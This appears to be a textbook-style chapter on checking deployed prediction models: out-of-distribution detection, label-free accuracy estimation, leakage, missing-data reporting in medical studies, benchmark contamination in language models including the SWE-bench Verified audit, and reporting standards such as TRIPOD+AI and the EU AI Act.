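CLL-TIM's operators have to wait two years to learn whether a prediction was right. In the meantime, they check the inputs and outputs every three months. The developers had chosen the cut-offs so that half of all predictions would be confident, but in the hospital system only a quarter were. This shortfall was a warning sign visible from the first day.

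Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores how unusual each new case is, for example by its distance from the nearest training cases or the model's lack of confidence, and flags cases that score above a threshold. Suppose the threshold flags 5% of familiar cases and 80% of unfamiliar ones, and 2% of all cases are unfamiliar. Among 1,000 cases, it then flags 16 of the 20 unfamiliar ones and 49 of the 980 familiar ones, so about three in four flags are false alarms. Even when a flagged case is unfamiliar, the model's prediction may be right, since an X-ray from a new machine, for example, can look unusual and still be easy to read.

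An operator who has a batch of new cases can compare the distribution of their inputs with that of the training data. This detects smaller changes, but as Leest and colleagues warned, such drift is only a weak sign of lost accuracy.

**Accuracy estimation without labels** tries to predict the loss itself. One simple method is average thresholded confidence (ATC). It needs a labelled validation set from the training distribution and works as follows:

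1. Measure the error on the validation set. Suppose it is 10%.
2. Find the confidence cut-off below which exactly 10% of the validation cases fall.
3. Count the share of new cases below the same cut-off. Suppose it is 27%.
4. Estimate the accuracy on the new cases as 100% − 27% = 73%.

The method assumes only that the share of cases below the cut-off stays equal to the share the model gets wrong when the population changes. They need not be the same cases. The probabilities don't have to be well calibrated either, because if a model overstates its confidence everywhere but still ranks cases in the same order, the cut-off moves too and the estimate stays the same. The 73% has a standard error of about 4 points with 100 new cases and about 1.4 points with 1,000.

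ATC fails when the model is wrong with high confidence. For example, the model that learned to treat a portable X-ray machine as a sign of illness may confidently label many healthy patients as ill at a hospital that uses the machine for everybody. If 12% of cases fall below the confidence cut-off and the model is wrong on 40% of all cases, ATC estimates an accuracy of 88% when the true accuracy is 60%.

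Under pure concept shift, as when a better drug arrives, the confidence scores don't change and neither does the estimate. No other method that uses only inputs can detect such a change without an extra assumption.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ATC and nine other methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by estimated accuracy and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. They called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7. The table shows some results for ATC and for agreement, a method based on how often different models give the same answer.

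| Dataset and shift | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial damage (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images, later years and other regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
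| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods worked on artificially damaged images, the kind that earlier studies had mostly used to test them. They did much worse on many natural shifts, and worst on subgroups for which a cue from training is misleading. Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause. In a collection of celebrity portraits, for example, most blond people are women, and models confidently classify blond men as not blond. To check whether small subgroups are difficult in themselves, the researchers also split PACS, the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, by the type of object shown. These subgroups have no strong misleading cue, and the five methods tested on them did not break down.

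Results on the two medical datasets are among the worst in the table, which is discouraging for hospitals. The benchmark is also easier in one respect than what an operator needs, because a method can rank a hundred models perfectly and still overestimate the accuracy of each by 20 points. An operator usually has one model and wants to know whether it is still good enough. These methods can therefore justify a closer look at a model, but a favorable estimate is no reason to skip checking real outcomes.

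### What observation cannot separate

When a deployed model does worse than expected, several things have usually changed at once. The Danish hospital patients were older than the research patients, and 40.6% of them had an event within two years, compared with 33% of the research patients. They also came from two hospitals instead of nine, and had shorter laboratory histories and missing stages. The 31 patients with recorded stage and IGHV status were not a random sample, since 68% of them had an event. Some of the model's better results on this group may therefore be due to other differences between these patients and the rest.

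In a small experiment, the team could separate the two by hiding stage and IGHV status for patients with complete records and running the model again. Any drop in performance would then come from the missing inputs. Separating the causes is harder for the sepsis model, because the four health systems differ in at least three ways, including their patients, how quickly they run blood counts and where sepsis begins. Four results are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

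Treatment causes a problem that is harder to fix, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose that a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the 40 cases. The records then show that 20 patients deteriorated, so only 20% of the alarms appear correct when 40% were. The more cases a model helps doctors prevent, the less accurate it may appear, and retraining it on these records would make it underestimate the risk to similar patients if they are not treated.

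Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as septic only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, so the patient can meet the definition because of the alert. The researchers acknowledge that this could have inflated the measured accuracy. They point out that the number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, and that the old version had already been sending alerts. However, only the new version's alerts reached doctors during the study, so the effect may have favoured it over the old one. Running both versions silently would have avoided this, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

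This problem could be even more direct for CLL-TIM, because the outcome it predicts includes treatment. If a high-risk score leads doctors to start treatment sooner, the prediction comes true. This probably had little effect on the published results, which come from past records, but it could affect the checks that the hospitals now make every three months. The trial mentioned earlier will partly address this problem. It randomly assigns high-risk patients to three months of preventive drugs or to the usual observation, and the observation group will show how often high-risk predictions come true without the early drugs. The trial enrols no patients whom the model rates as low-risk, so it can't show how many cases the model misses.

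## Audits of published performance claims

An independent test at the University of Michigan showed that the first sepsis alarm performed far worse than its developer's documentation suggested. Most published models never get such a test, so readers have to judge them by what the developers wrote. Several research groups have counted how often developers disclose enough for readers to do this.

Such a count measures disclosure, not the quality of the work. If a paper doesn't mention missing values, the data may have been complete, or the researchers may have ignored the gaps or handled them well without reporting it. Some may not know how the gaps were handled, because many regression programs drop incomplete cases automatically.

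### Missing values in medical studies

*Overcoming Missing Data* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Nijman and colleagues (2022) of 152 medical prediction studies from 2018 and 2019 that used machine learning. Of these, 56 (37%) did not mention missing data. The other 96 gave some account of how they handled it, but 46 of them did not report how much data was missing, and only 7 of the 96 suggested why. Most of the 96 (65) used deletion, usually dropping every patient with missing values, and 8 used multiple imputation.

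Newer reviews cover narrower topics. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hypoglycaemia Risk Prediction Models for Type 2 Diabetes*, searched nine databases up to May 2025 and found 25 studies with 45 models that predict dangerously low blood sugar. Two reviewers independently extracted each study's details, and a third settled disagreements. Ren and colleagues searched one database and found 51 studies of models that predict heart disease and stroke in people with type 2 diabetes. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes* covers models for women who had diabetes in pregnancy and for their children.

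| Topic of the review | Sample | Handling of gaps stated | Amount missing stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning in medicine, 2018–2019 | 152 studies | 63% | 33% |
| Diabetes in pregnancy | 115 models | 57% | 19% |
| Low blood sugar | 45 models | 38% | No count given |
| Heart disease and stroke in diabetes | 51 studies | 75% | 43% |

The 38% is a share of models (17 of 45). One study in that review presented seven models without reporting a method for missing values, so it is counted seven times. Counted by study, the figure is 12 of 25, or 48%. The four rows also cover different topics and periods, so comparing them can't show whether reporting has improved.

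Ren and colleagues found that researchers reported missing data in 9 of 15 studies up to 2015 (60%) and in 31 of 36 later ones (86%), and suggest that a reporting guideline from 2015 helped. The rise is about 1.9 standard errors, so chance could explain it. Later studies may also have used more hospital records, which have more gaps to report.

Some studies may not report how they handled missing data because of the model they chose. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* points out that methods such as XGBoost accept incomplete cases by design, so their users have no separate step to describe. Readers still need to know that the software handled the missing values, because this can leave the model exposed to missingness shift.

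Someone who only reads the papers can't tell these cases apart. Comparing the number of patients enrolled with the number analysed would reveal some of the unreported deletions, and asking the researchers would settle many of the rest.

### Different methods in development and validation

A study can describe its handling of missing data fully and still give a misleading score if it treats the gaps differently when it tests the model. In the worked example from the theory sections, *Y* = *X*₁ + 2*X*₂ + noise, the best predictor has a mean squared error of 1 for complete cases and 4 for cases without *X*₂. If 20% of patients lack *X*₂, the average is

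0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6.

A researcher who develops the model with imputation but deletes patients with missing values from the validation data will report an error of 1. That figure is correct for patients with complete data, but the model will also be used for the others.

Ren and colleagues checked whether studies handled missing data the same way in development and validation. In their results section, they report that 6 of the 11 studies with missing data in both stages did, while two imputed values in development but deleted cases in validation. In their discussion section, they give the first figure as 7 of 13. They don't explain the difference, but by either count, only a little over half of the studies were consistent.

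Even this may be too generous, because consistency here means only using the same kind of method at both stages. A researcher who fills gaps in the training data with the training average, and gaps in the validation data with the validation average, counts as consistent because both are mean imputation. But a clinic with one new patient can't compute a second average, so the validation doesn't match deployment. A researcher who excludes patients with missing data at both stages is also consistent, but has no evidence of how the model performs on such patients.

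### How often researchers test models elsewhere

The figure most often quoted for external validation needs some care because it comes from a keyword search. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, state that fewer than 4% of studies in leading medical informatics journals included an external validation. They searched a publication database for articles from 2010 to 2023 in nine journals. Of the 6,459 that mentioned machine learning or deep learning in the title, abstract or keywords, 239 (3.7%) also contained "external validation", "externally" or "external dataset" in those fields.

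The search found articles that mention external validation, but nobody checked which of them had done it. It misses an article that says a model was tested "at a second hospital" without using the term, and it includes one whose abstract only says that external validation is still needed. The 6,459 articles also include some to which external validation hardly applies, because the researchers did not filter out reviews or editorials.

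The choice of journals also affects the overall share. The share was 21.8% in *Lancet Digital Health* and 0.9% in the *Journal of Medical Systems*. *Computers in Biology and Medicine*, which supplied almost a third of the articles, had a share of 1.6%. Without it, the overall share would be 4.7%.

Reviewers who read the studies found higher shares. In the review by Wei and colleagues, 11 of 45 models (24%) had an external validation, as did 16 of the 51 studies (31%) in the review by Ren and colleagues. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* counted 19 external validations alongside 152 newly developed models. These reviews cover only prediction models, which explains part of the gap. Validations left out of abstracts probably explain less of it, because researchers who have tested a model at another hospital have good reason to mention it there. The share of studies with an external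 validation seems low, but well above 3.7%.

Marconi and Cabitza also found that 232 of the 239 articles appeared in the last five years of the period. Publications on machine learning multiplied in those years too, so such articles will have grown less as a share of the field than in number.

Some reported validations are uninformative. Researchers described how they had done the validation for only 6 of the 11 externally validated models for low blood sugar. For the other 5, a reader can't tell whether the second dataset was separate from the first. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* rated 15 of the 19 external validations it assessed as having a high risk of bias.

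### Leakage

Leakage is an error in the work itself, whereas the counts so far concern information missing from papers. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines it as a spurious relation between inputs and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relation does not hold in the cases the study makes claims about, so the test score is usually too high. Contamination is one form of leakage.

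One common route is imputation before the split. Suppose that half of all patients are ill, and that a blood marker averages 1 in ill patients and 0 in well ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A rule that calls patients ill if the marker is above 0.5 is right 69% of the time. Now suppose the marker is missing at random for half of the patients. For them the model can only guess, so its true accuracy is

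0.5 × 69% + 0.5 × 50% ≈ 60%.

A researcher runs an imputation program on the whole table before splitting it, and the program uses every column, including the outcome. It fills the gaps with about 1 for ill patients and about 0 for well ones. The same rule is now right for every patient with a filled-in value, including those in the test set, and the measured accuracy is

0.5 × 69% + 0.5 × 100% ≈ 85%.

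No clinic could reproduce this, because a new patient's outcome is unknown. The mistake is easy to make, since statisticians who estimate parameters are advised to include the outcome when they impute. A version that fills gaps with the average of the whole column does less harm, because the test patients affect that average only slightly and the score will hardly change.

An input that reveals the outcome can also inflate a model's measured performance. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from the use of blood pressure drugs. The antibiotic orders in the first sepsis model were a milder case. Whether an input is legitimate depends on what a doctor would know at the time of the prediction, so an auditor needs medical knowledge to judge it.

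Leakage also occurs when the same people are in both the training and test sets. Suppose a study has ten tissue images from each patient and puts a random 80% of all images in the training set. The chance that a test image has none of its patient's other nine images in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The model can then score well by recognising patients, although the researchers want to know how it does on new ones. Researchers can prevent this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

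Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers in which researchers had found such errors in their own fields, affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 such reviews, covering 648 affected papers across 30 fields. The table lists some of the larger reviews.

| Field and year of the review | Papers reviewed | Papers affected | Problems found |
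|---|---|---|---|
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 | Illegitimate inputs, data from the future, related cases in both sets |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 | Several, including preparing both sets together |
| Medicine, 2023 | 65 | 27 | No separate test set |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 | Related cases in both sets |

The shares run from 15% to 91%, but averaging them would be misleading because the list contains only reviews that found errors, and each used its own sample and its own definition of an error. Kapoor and Narayanan also count an unrepresentative test set as leakage, which many researchers would call a problem of external validity. But most of the reviewers read the papers and not the code, so they will have missed errors, and Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call their total a lower bound. The total grew from 294 to 648 because more people looked, so the growth isn't evidence that leakage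 has become more common.

### Rerunning the analysis

Kapoor and Narayanan also repeated the calculations in papers on predicting civil war, several of which had claimed that complex models do far better than logistic regression. Their search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, had a separate test set and came with complete code and data. They found errors in four of the 12, the only four that had claimed an advantage for complex models.

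Three of the four errors involved imputation. One team imputed the training and test data together, and two others wrongly reused an imputed dataset. The fourth team used proxies for the outcome as inputs. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their lead in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

Rerunning an analysis gives much stronger evidence than counting what researchers wrote, because it measures how much of a claimed result remains after errors are corrected. According to the Princeton list, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. But rerunning an analysis is possible only when researchers share everything needed to do it, and teams that share their code may be more careful than average. It is unknown how many of the other civil war papers contain similar errors.

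The re-analysis also found that nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models, a problem that can occur without leakage. One of the test sets contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The model's reported AUROC of 0.85 on that set had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95, which is too wide to rank the model above its rivals.

### Disclosure by developers of language models

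Medical researchers choose both their training set and their test set, so they can at least keep the two apart. With language models, one organisation chooses the training data and usually keeps it secret, while others publish the test questions on the web. Outsiders mostly depend on the developer to find out whether the test questions were in the training data.

In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) surveyed one flagship model from each of 30 developers. They searched papers, technical reports and company websites for words such as "contamination" and "overlap", and read the passages they found. A developer scored 1 if it had released its training data, or if it had published overlap figures for its tests with a clear description of the method. Otherwise it scored 0.

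Nine of the 30 scored 1, four of them for open training data. Of the remaining 21, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had too little detail about its method, and for the other 20 the researchers found no analysis. (The paper's text puts the remainder at 23, but its own table lists 21.)

Unlike the medical reviews, this survey included an attempt to separate work not done from work not reported. The researchers invited every developer that had scored 0 to point out or supply missing information, which brought in new information about three more models. Those developers had either done analyses without publishing them or could produce them quickly when asked. The developers that sent nothing may not have done the work, or may have done it without reporting it.

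The score also does not measure the quality of an analysis, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 scored 1 because OpenAI had published an overlap analysis, yet they use GPT-4 as their example of a misleading claim. OpenAI had reported strong results on Codeforces programming problems and said it found no contamination. A user later showed that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Even with so few problems, a fall from 100% to zero is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

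Overlap between test questions and training data is difficult to measure, even with full access to the data. A typical method looks for *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or word pieces. A question counts as contaminated if a large part of it consists of runs that also occur in the training data. Meta used runs of eight for Llama 3.1. This method finds copies, but it can miss a paraphrase or a translation, and it can flag a question that only contains a common quotation.

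Developers can make such figures useful by scoring questions that overlap with the training data separately from those that don't. Suppose a model is right on 80% of 1,000 questions, and 300 of them overlap with the training data. If it scores 94% on those 300 and 74% on the other 700, the lower score is a better guide to how it will do on new questions. It is still an imperfect guide, because questions that circulate widely on the web may also be easier.

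A later survey, *What Carries Forward?* (2026), scored 41 model releases from 17 families on 24 yes-or-no questions about pretraining. None of the 41 got credit for reporting train-test overlap, compared with nine out of 30 in the first survey. The later survey had a stricter rule, which required developers to report overlap for every capability evaluation they published, so the two results don't show that disclosure has become worse. Llama 3.1, for example, scored 1 in the first survey and 0 in the second on the basis of the same report, which covers the key benchmarks but leaves out others.

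*Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that 58 of 177 papers using these models (33%) discussed contamination as a threat to their results, and that such discussion increased from 2023 to 2025. The share that tested for contamination may be lower, since a paper can discuss the threat without testing for it.

### Looking for leaked questions from outside

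Outsiders can sometimes detect contamination without access to the training data. They can give a model the name of a test and the first half of a question, and check whether it completes the question word for word. They can also check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published order of the questions than to a shuffled one, which it should not do if it was never trained on the file. According to Zhang and colleagues, such methods need a question to have appeared often enough in training, and a developer could train a model not to reveal memorized data. These methods can therefore provide strong evidence of contamination but only weak evidence that a test is clean.

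*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, some base models (which have been through pretraining but not the later stages of training) reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked items, some scores fell substantially and the ranking of the models changed.

Giving zero credit for those questions could make the corrected scores too low, because a model might have solved some of them without having memorized the answers. The scores could also be too high, because the same test misses items that a model has memorized but does not recite. The finding matters for the experiments on further training described earlier, many of which start from a public base model. If that model has already memorized the test answers, a gain after fine-tuning may only reflect better recall.

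### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of whether a model can repair real software. The model receives a program and a description of a fault and must write a correction, which automatic tests then check. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

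The audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. It also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems OpenAI examined had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, which lowers scores.

The 138 audited problems were chosen because models often failed to solve them, and they make up 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 problems. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so a sample of failures will contain a higher share of them than the rest of the benchmark. The 59.4% found to be flawed amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. An audit of failures also can't find tests that accept wrong solutions, because problems with that flaw look easy.

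The two faults are worse together. Suppose the 82 tests reject every solution except one close to the original programmer's. A model that had never seen the originals could then solve at most 418 of the 500 problems, or 83.6%, however good it was, while a model that remembered them could score higher. Near the top of the scale, scores would depend more on memory than on skill, and a developer choosing between two models by score might pick the one whose training data was more contaminated.

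OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it has an interest in which tests researchers keep using. Ideally, an independent group should repeat the audit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

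## Reporting standards and a worked performance report

Medical researchers have agreed on what a study should report, which is partly why reviewers can count how many medical studies fail to mention missing data. Other fields have similar standards, some legally binding and others advisory. Most cover what a developer discloses, not how well the model has to perform.

### Guidelines for clinical prediction models

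The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a clinical prediction model. It replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist and covers both regression and machine learning. The table lists the items most relevant to missing and unseen data.

| Item | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| 5a | Where the development and test data came from, and how representative they are |
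| 11 | How they handled missing data, and why they left out any data |
| 12d, 23b | How they dealt with differences between hospitals or countries, and the results if they examined them |
| 16 | Differences between development and test data in setting, eligibility, outcome and inputs |
| 20b | The amount of missing data, for each data source where applicable |
| 20c | How the important inputs are distributed in the test data, compared with the development data |
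| 23a | Performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups |
| 26 | Limitations such as missing data or an unrepresentative sample, and their effects |
| 27a | How to handle poor or unavailable inputs when using the model |

Item 27a is probably the most useful of these for missing data, because it concerns future patients. But it applies only to studies that develop a model, so it doesn't cover a team that tests an existing model at a new hospital, even though that team may be the first to see which inputs are missing there.

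The checklist does not prescribe how to build or test a model. A researcher who deletes every incomplete case and explains why has satisfied item 11. To judge whether the methods were sound, a reader can use the companion tool by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it, including these:

- Did the choice of participants produce a representative dataset?
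- Will the inputs be available at the time when doctors are meant to use the model?
- Did the researchers handle patients with missing data appropriately?
- If they split the data, is there evidence that they avoided leakage?
- If they used resampling, such as cross-validation, did they repeat every step of development each time?
- Did they measure performance appropriately, for example by checking calibration?

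The assessor then rates the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. Bias here means a systematic error in the measured performance, which Moons and colleagues distinguish from the imprecision of a small test set. An assessor may give a low rating to a study without external validation if the dataset was large, the researchers validated the model internally and the rest of the study was sound, so a low risk of bias does not mean that the model works elsewhere. The assessor separately rates applicability, which is whether the study's patients resemble the assessor's own. A hospital considering a model needs both ratings.

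### Model cards and the NIST framework

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A card describes the model's intended uses and its training and test data, and breaks down its results by relevant factors. These factors can include groups of people, instruments and surroundings, so a card for an image model might list its accuracy by camera and lighting. However, the developer chooses the factors, so a card can omit results for missing inputs.

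The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, advises organisations to measure performance under conditions similar to deployment and to document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. The framework is voluntary and sets no minimum accuracy, so each organisation decides what is acceptable.

### The EU AI Act

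The EU AI Act is binding, but its duties on data and accuracy apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and take account of where people will use the system.

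According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The law therefore requires performance, not just disclosure, but the article sets no numerical threshold. A developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether 82% is appropriate. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually make "appropriate" more precise.

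According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must state the expected accuracy, the metrics the developer used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. When appropriate, they must also give the performance for specific groups and specifications for the input data. Neither Article 13 nor Article 15 mentions missing inputs, but a missing blood test that lowers accuracy seems to be a circumstance that the instructions must disclose.

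None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, and the National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the duties on stand-alone systems would have begun. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the accuracy duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to these systems, which include those used in employment and credit. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. (Medical device law already has its own requirements for clinical evidence.)

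### Learning assurance in aviation

Engineers who write ordinary aviation software start from requirements and check the finished program against each one. A trained network has no lines of code that correspond to a given requirement, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has added steps for data and training, which it calls learning assurance. Engineers check the data, train the model, verify it, and then verify the version that will run in the actual system. They also check the data and the training independently.

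The process relies on the operational design domain, a description of the conditions under which the system is meant to work. A developer who has written one can compare it with the test data to see which conditions are absent, which they couldn't learn from a test score alone.

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), by Airbus Protect and two other contractors, tried out methods for these steps. One example, a program that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, had a target word error rate of 10%, regardless of background noise, accent or speed of speech. This is much more specific than "appropriate" because it gives both a number and the conditions under which it has to hold. But it was a target for a research project, and the report does not bind EASA.

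The contractors also identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate any of these factors, and every method needed expert analysis. Article 10 of the AI Act requires data with these two properties, so compliance will probably depend heavily on expert judgement too.

The table compares the documents.

| Document | Binding? | Requirement for performance |
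|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | No, unless a journal requires it | None, disclosure only |
| PROBAST+AI | No | None, but it helps readers judge whether a result is credible |
| Model cards | No | None, disclosure only |
| NIST framework | No | The organisation sets its own |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None, disclosure only |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from the same dates | An "appropriate" level, with no number |
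| EASA learning assurance | Guidance for companies that seek approval | Depends on the targets for each system |

### Filling gaps the same way at every stage

Values can be missing when researchers develop a model, when they validate it and when a doctor uses it. The stored rule for filling gaps, described earlier, must stay the same at all three stages, which rules out some methods that work well for other purposes.

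*Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of imputation. Deterministic imputation replaces each gap with a single predicted value. Stochastic imputation, which includes multiple imputation, draws a value at random from a range of plausible ones. Stochastic imputation gives unbiased results only if the outcome is used to fill the gaps, and deterministic imputation only if it is not.

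A small example shows why. Let *Y* = *X* + noise, where *X* and the noise are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. *X* is missing completely at random for half of the patients. The table gives the slope from a linear regression of *Y* on *X* in a large sample after imputation. The true slope is 1.

| Filler for *X* | Outcome used | Outcome not used |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value (deterministic) | 1.33 | 1 |
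| Random draw (stochastic) | 1 | 0.5 |

The expected value of *X* for a given *Y* is 0.5*Y*. If the program fills in missing values of *X* with this expected value, *Y* is exactly twice *X* in every imputed case, and the regression mixes this false slope of 2 with the true slope of 1. Drawing *X* at random from its distribution given *Y* restores the natural scatter and removes the problem. But a draw that ignores *Y* biases the slope toward zero.

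As in the earlier example of leakage, a new patient's outcome is unknown, so a doctor can't use the rule 0.5*Y*. Multiple imputation can get around this by adding the new patient to the development data, imputing the unknown outcome, using that to impute the missing inputs, and then predicting the outcome again. This takes time, and the hospital or the developer has to keep all the original patients' records in secure storage. Deterministic imputation without the outcome needs only two stored formulas, one to fill the gap and one to make the prediction. Mi and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which the two approaches performed about equally well.

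The order of the steps matters in internal validation too. Researchers with a single dataset often use bootstrapping, which measures how much a model's score benefits from testing on its own training data. Mi and colleagues recommend drawing the samples before imputing. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Draw patients at random from the incomplete table, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original.
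2. Learn the imputation rule from this sample, without the outcome, and train the model on the result.
3. Score the model on the sample and on the original table, using the same imputation rule for both.
4. Repeat this many times, and subtract the average difference between the two scores from the score of the model trained and tested on the original table.

Imputing the whole table first would cause the leakage described in the previous section. Even with the right order, the corrected score can be slightly too high, because each sample contains about 63% of the original patients.

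### An invented performance report

Imagine a model that predicts whether an emergency patient with a cough and fever has bacterial pneumonia. One of its inputs is C-reactive protein (CRP), a blood marker of inflammation. The developer tests the model on 2,000 patients from the hospital that supplied the training data and on 500 from a new hospital, 100 of whom have no CRP result. The model is right for

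1,800 + 328 + 70 = 2,198

of the 2,500 patients, and the developer announces an accuracy of 87.9%.

The figure is correct, but it depends on how many patients the developer happened to test at each hospital. With 10,000 patients from the training hospital and the same accuracy in each group, the figure would have been 89.5%. A more useful report has a separate column for each group.

| | Training hospital | New hospital, CRP recorded | New hospital, no CRP | Pooled |
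|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 400 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Accuracy if the model answers every case | 90% ± 1.3 | 82% ± 3.8 | 70% ± 9.0 | 87.9% ± 1.3 |
| Patients with pneumonia | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30.4% |
| Average predicted risk | 30% | 36% | 28% | 30.9% |
| Another input missing | 6% | 15% | 22% | 8.1% |
| Abstention rate | 5% | 12% | 30% | 7.1% |
| Accuracy when it does not abstain | 92% | 86% | 79% | 90.7% |

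The report also needs some facts that don't fit in a table:

- **Handling of missing values:** CRP was missing for no patients at the training hospital and for 20% at the new one. A stored formula fills the gap from the other inputs, without using the diagnosis.
- **Origin of the test data:** the test set contains every eligible patient from March to August, after the training period. None of them was in the training data, and nobody used their results to choose settings. Two doctors made each diagnosis without seeing the model's prediction.
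- **Conditions not tested:** children, the winter flu season, any third hospital, and a change in the rules for ordering CRP.

The 95% confidence intervals in the accuracy row come from the formula

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of patients. For the 100 patients without CRP, this gives 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 9.0 points. The pooled interval runs from 86.6% to 89.2% and contains none of the three group accuracies. It is narrow because the sample is large, not because the figure describes anyone well.

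(The formula fails for small groups with extreme results. If a model is right for 20 out of 20 patients, it gives 100% ± 0. The Wilson interval, a better method for such cases, gives 84% to 100%.)

A manager at the new hospital would want to know the accuracy for all of its patients, which is 398 out of 500, or 79.6% ± 3.5. The manager of a third hospital can rely on the results much less. The ±3.8 for the new hospital's patients with a CRP result reflects chance in which patients came in, but not differences between hospitals. If true accuracy varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points, a 95% range for the third hospital would be about 82% ± 14, even if every patient there had a CRP result. Nobody can estimate that standard deviation from one new hospital. (These intervals also describe average accuracy, unlike the conformal intervals described earlier, which are for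 individual predictions.)

Pooling also hides the calibration errors. The average predicted risk of 30.9% is close to the observed 30.4% only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The model overestimates the risk for the new hospital's patients with a CRP result and underestimates it for those without one. Underestimating the risk is probably more dangerous, because doctors might send home patients who need antibiotics.

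The abstention rate matters because a model can raise its accuracy by refusing difficult cases. If the developer reported only the cases the model answered, the pooled accuracy would rise to 90.7%. But of the 100 patients without CRP, the model answers for 70 and is right for only 55.

The table does not show how much the missing test harms performance. The 12-point gap between 82% and 70% has an interval of about ±10 points, and doctors may have skipped the test for patients who were harder to diagnose anyway. The developer could measure the effect by hiding the CRP results of the other 400 patients, as suggested earlier for the leukaemia model.

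A paper that reports only the pooled accuracy might still satisfy a lenient reading of TRIPOD+AI. Item 23b covers differences between hospitals only if the researchers examined them, and item 23a lets the researchers decide which subgroups are important. Items 16 and 20b would at least reveal the second hospital and its missing CRP results, so a careful reader could ask about them.

### Whether checklists improve models

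A developer can complete every row of such a table and then deploy the same model unchanged. The evidence that checklists improve even the reporting is mixed. The rise in reporting of missing data after TRIPOD appeared in 2015, discussed in the previous section, could be due to chance. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, a 2021 review of cancer models, concluded that reporting still needed to improve.

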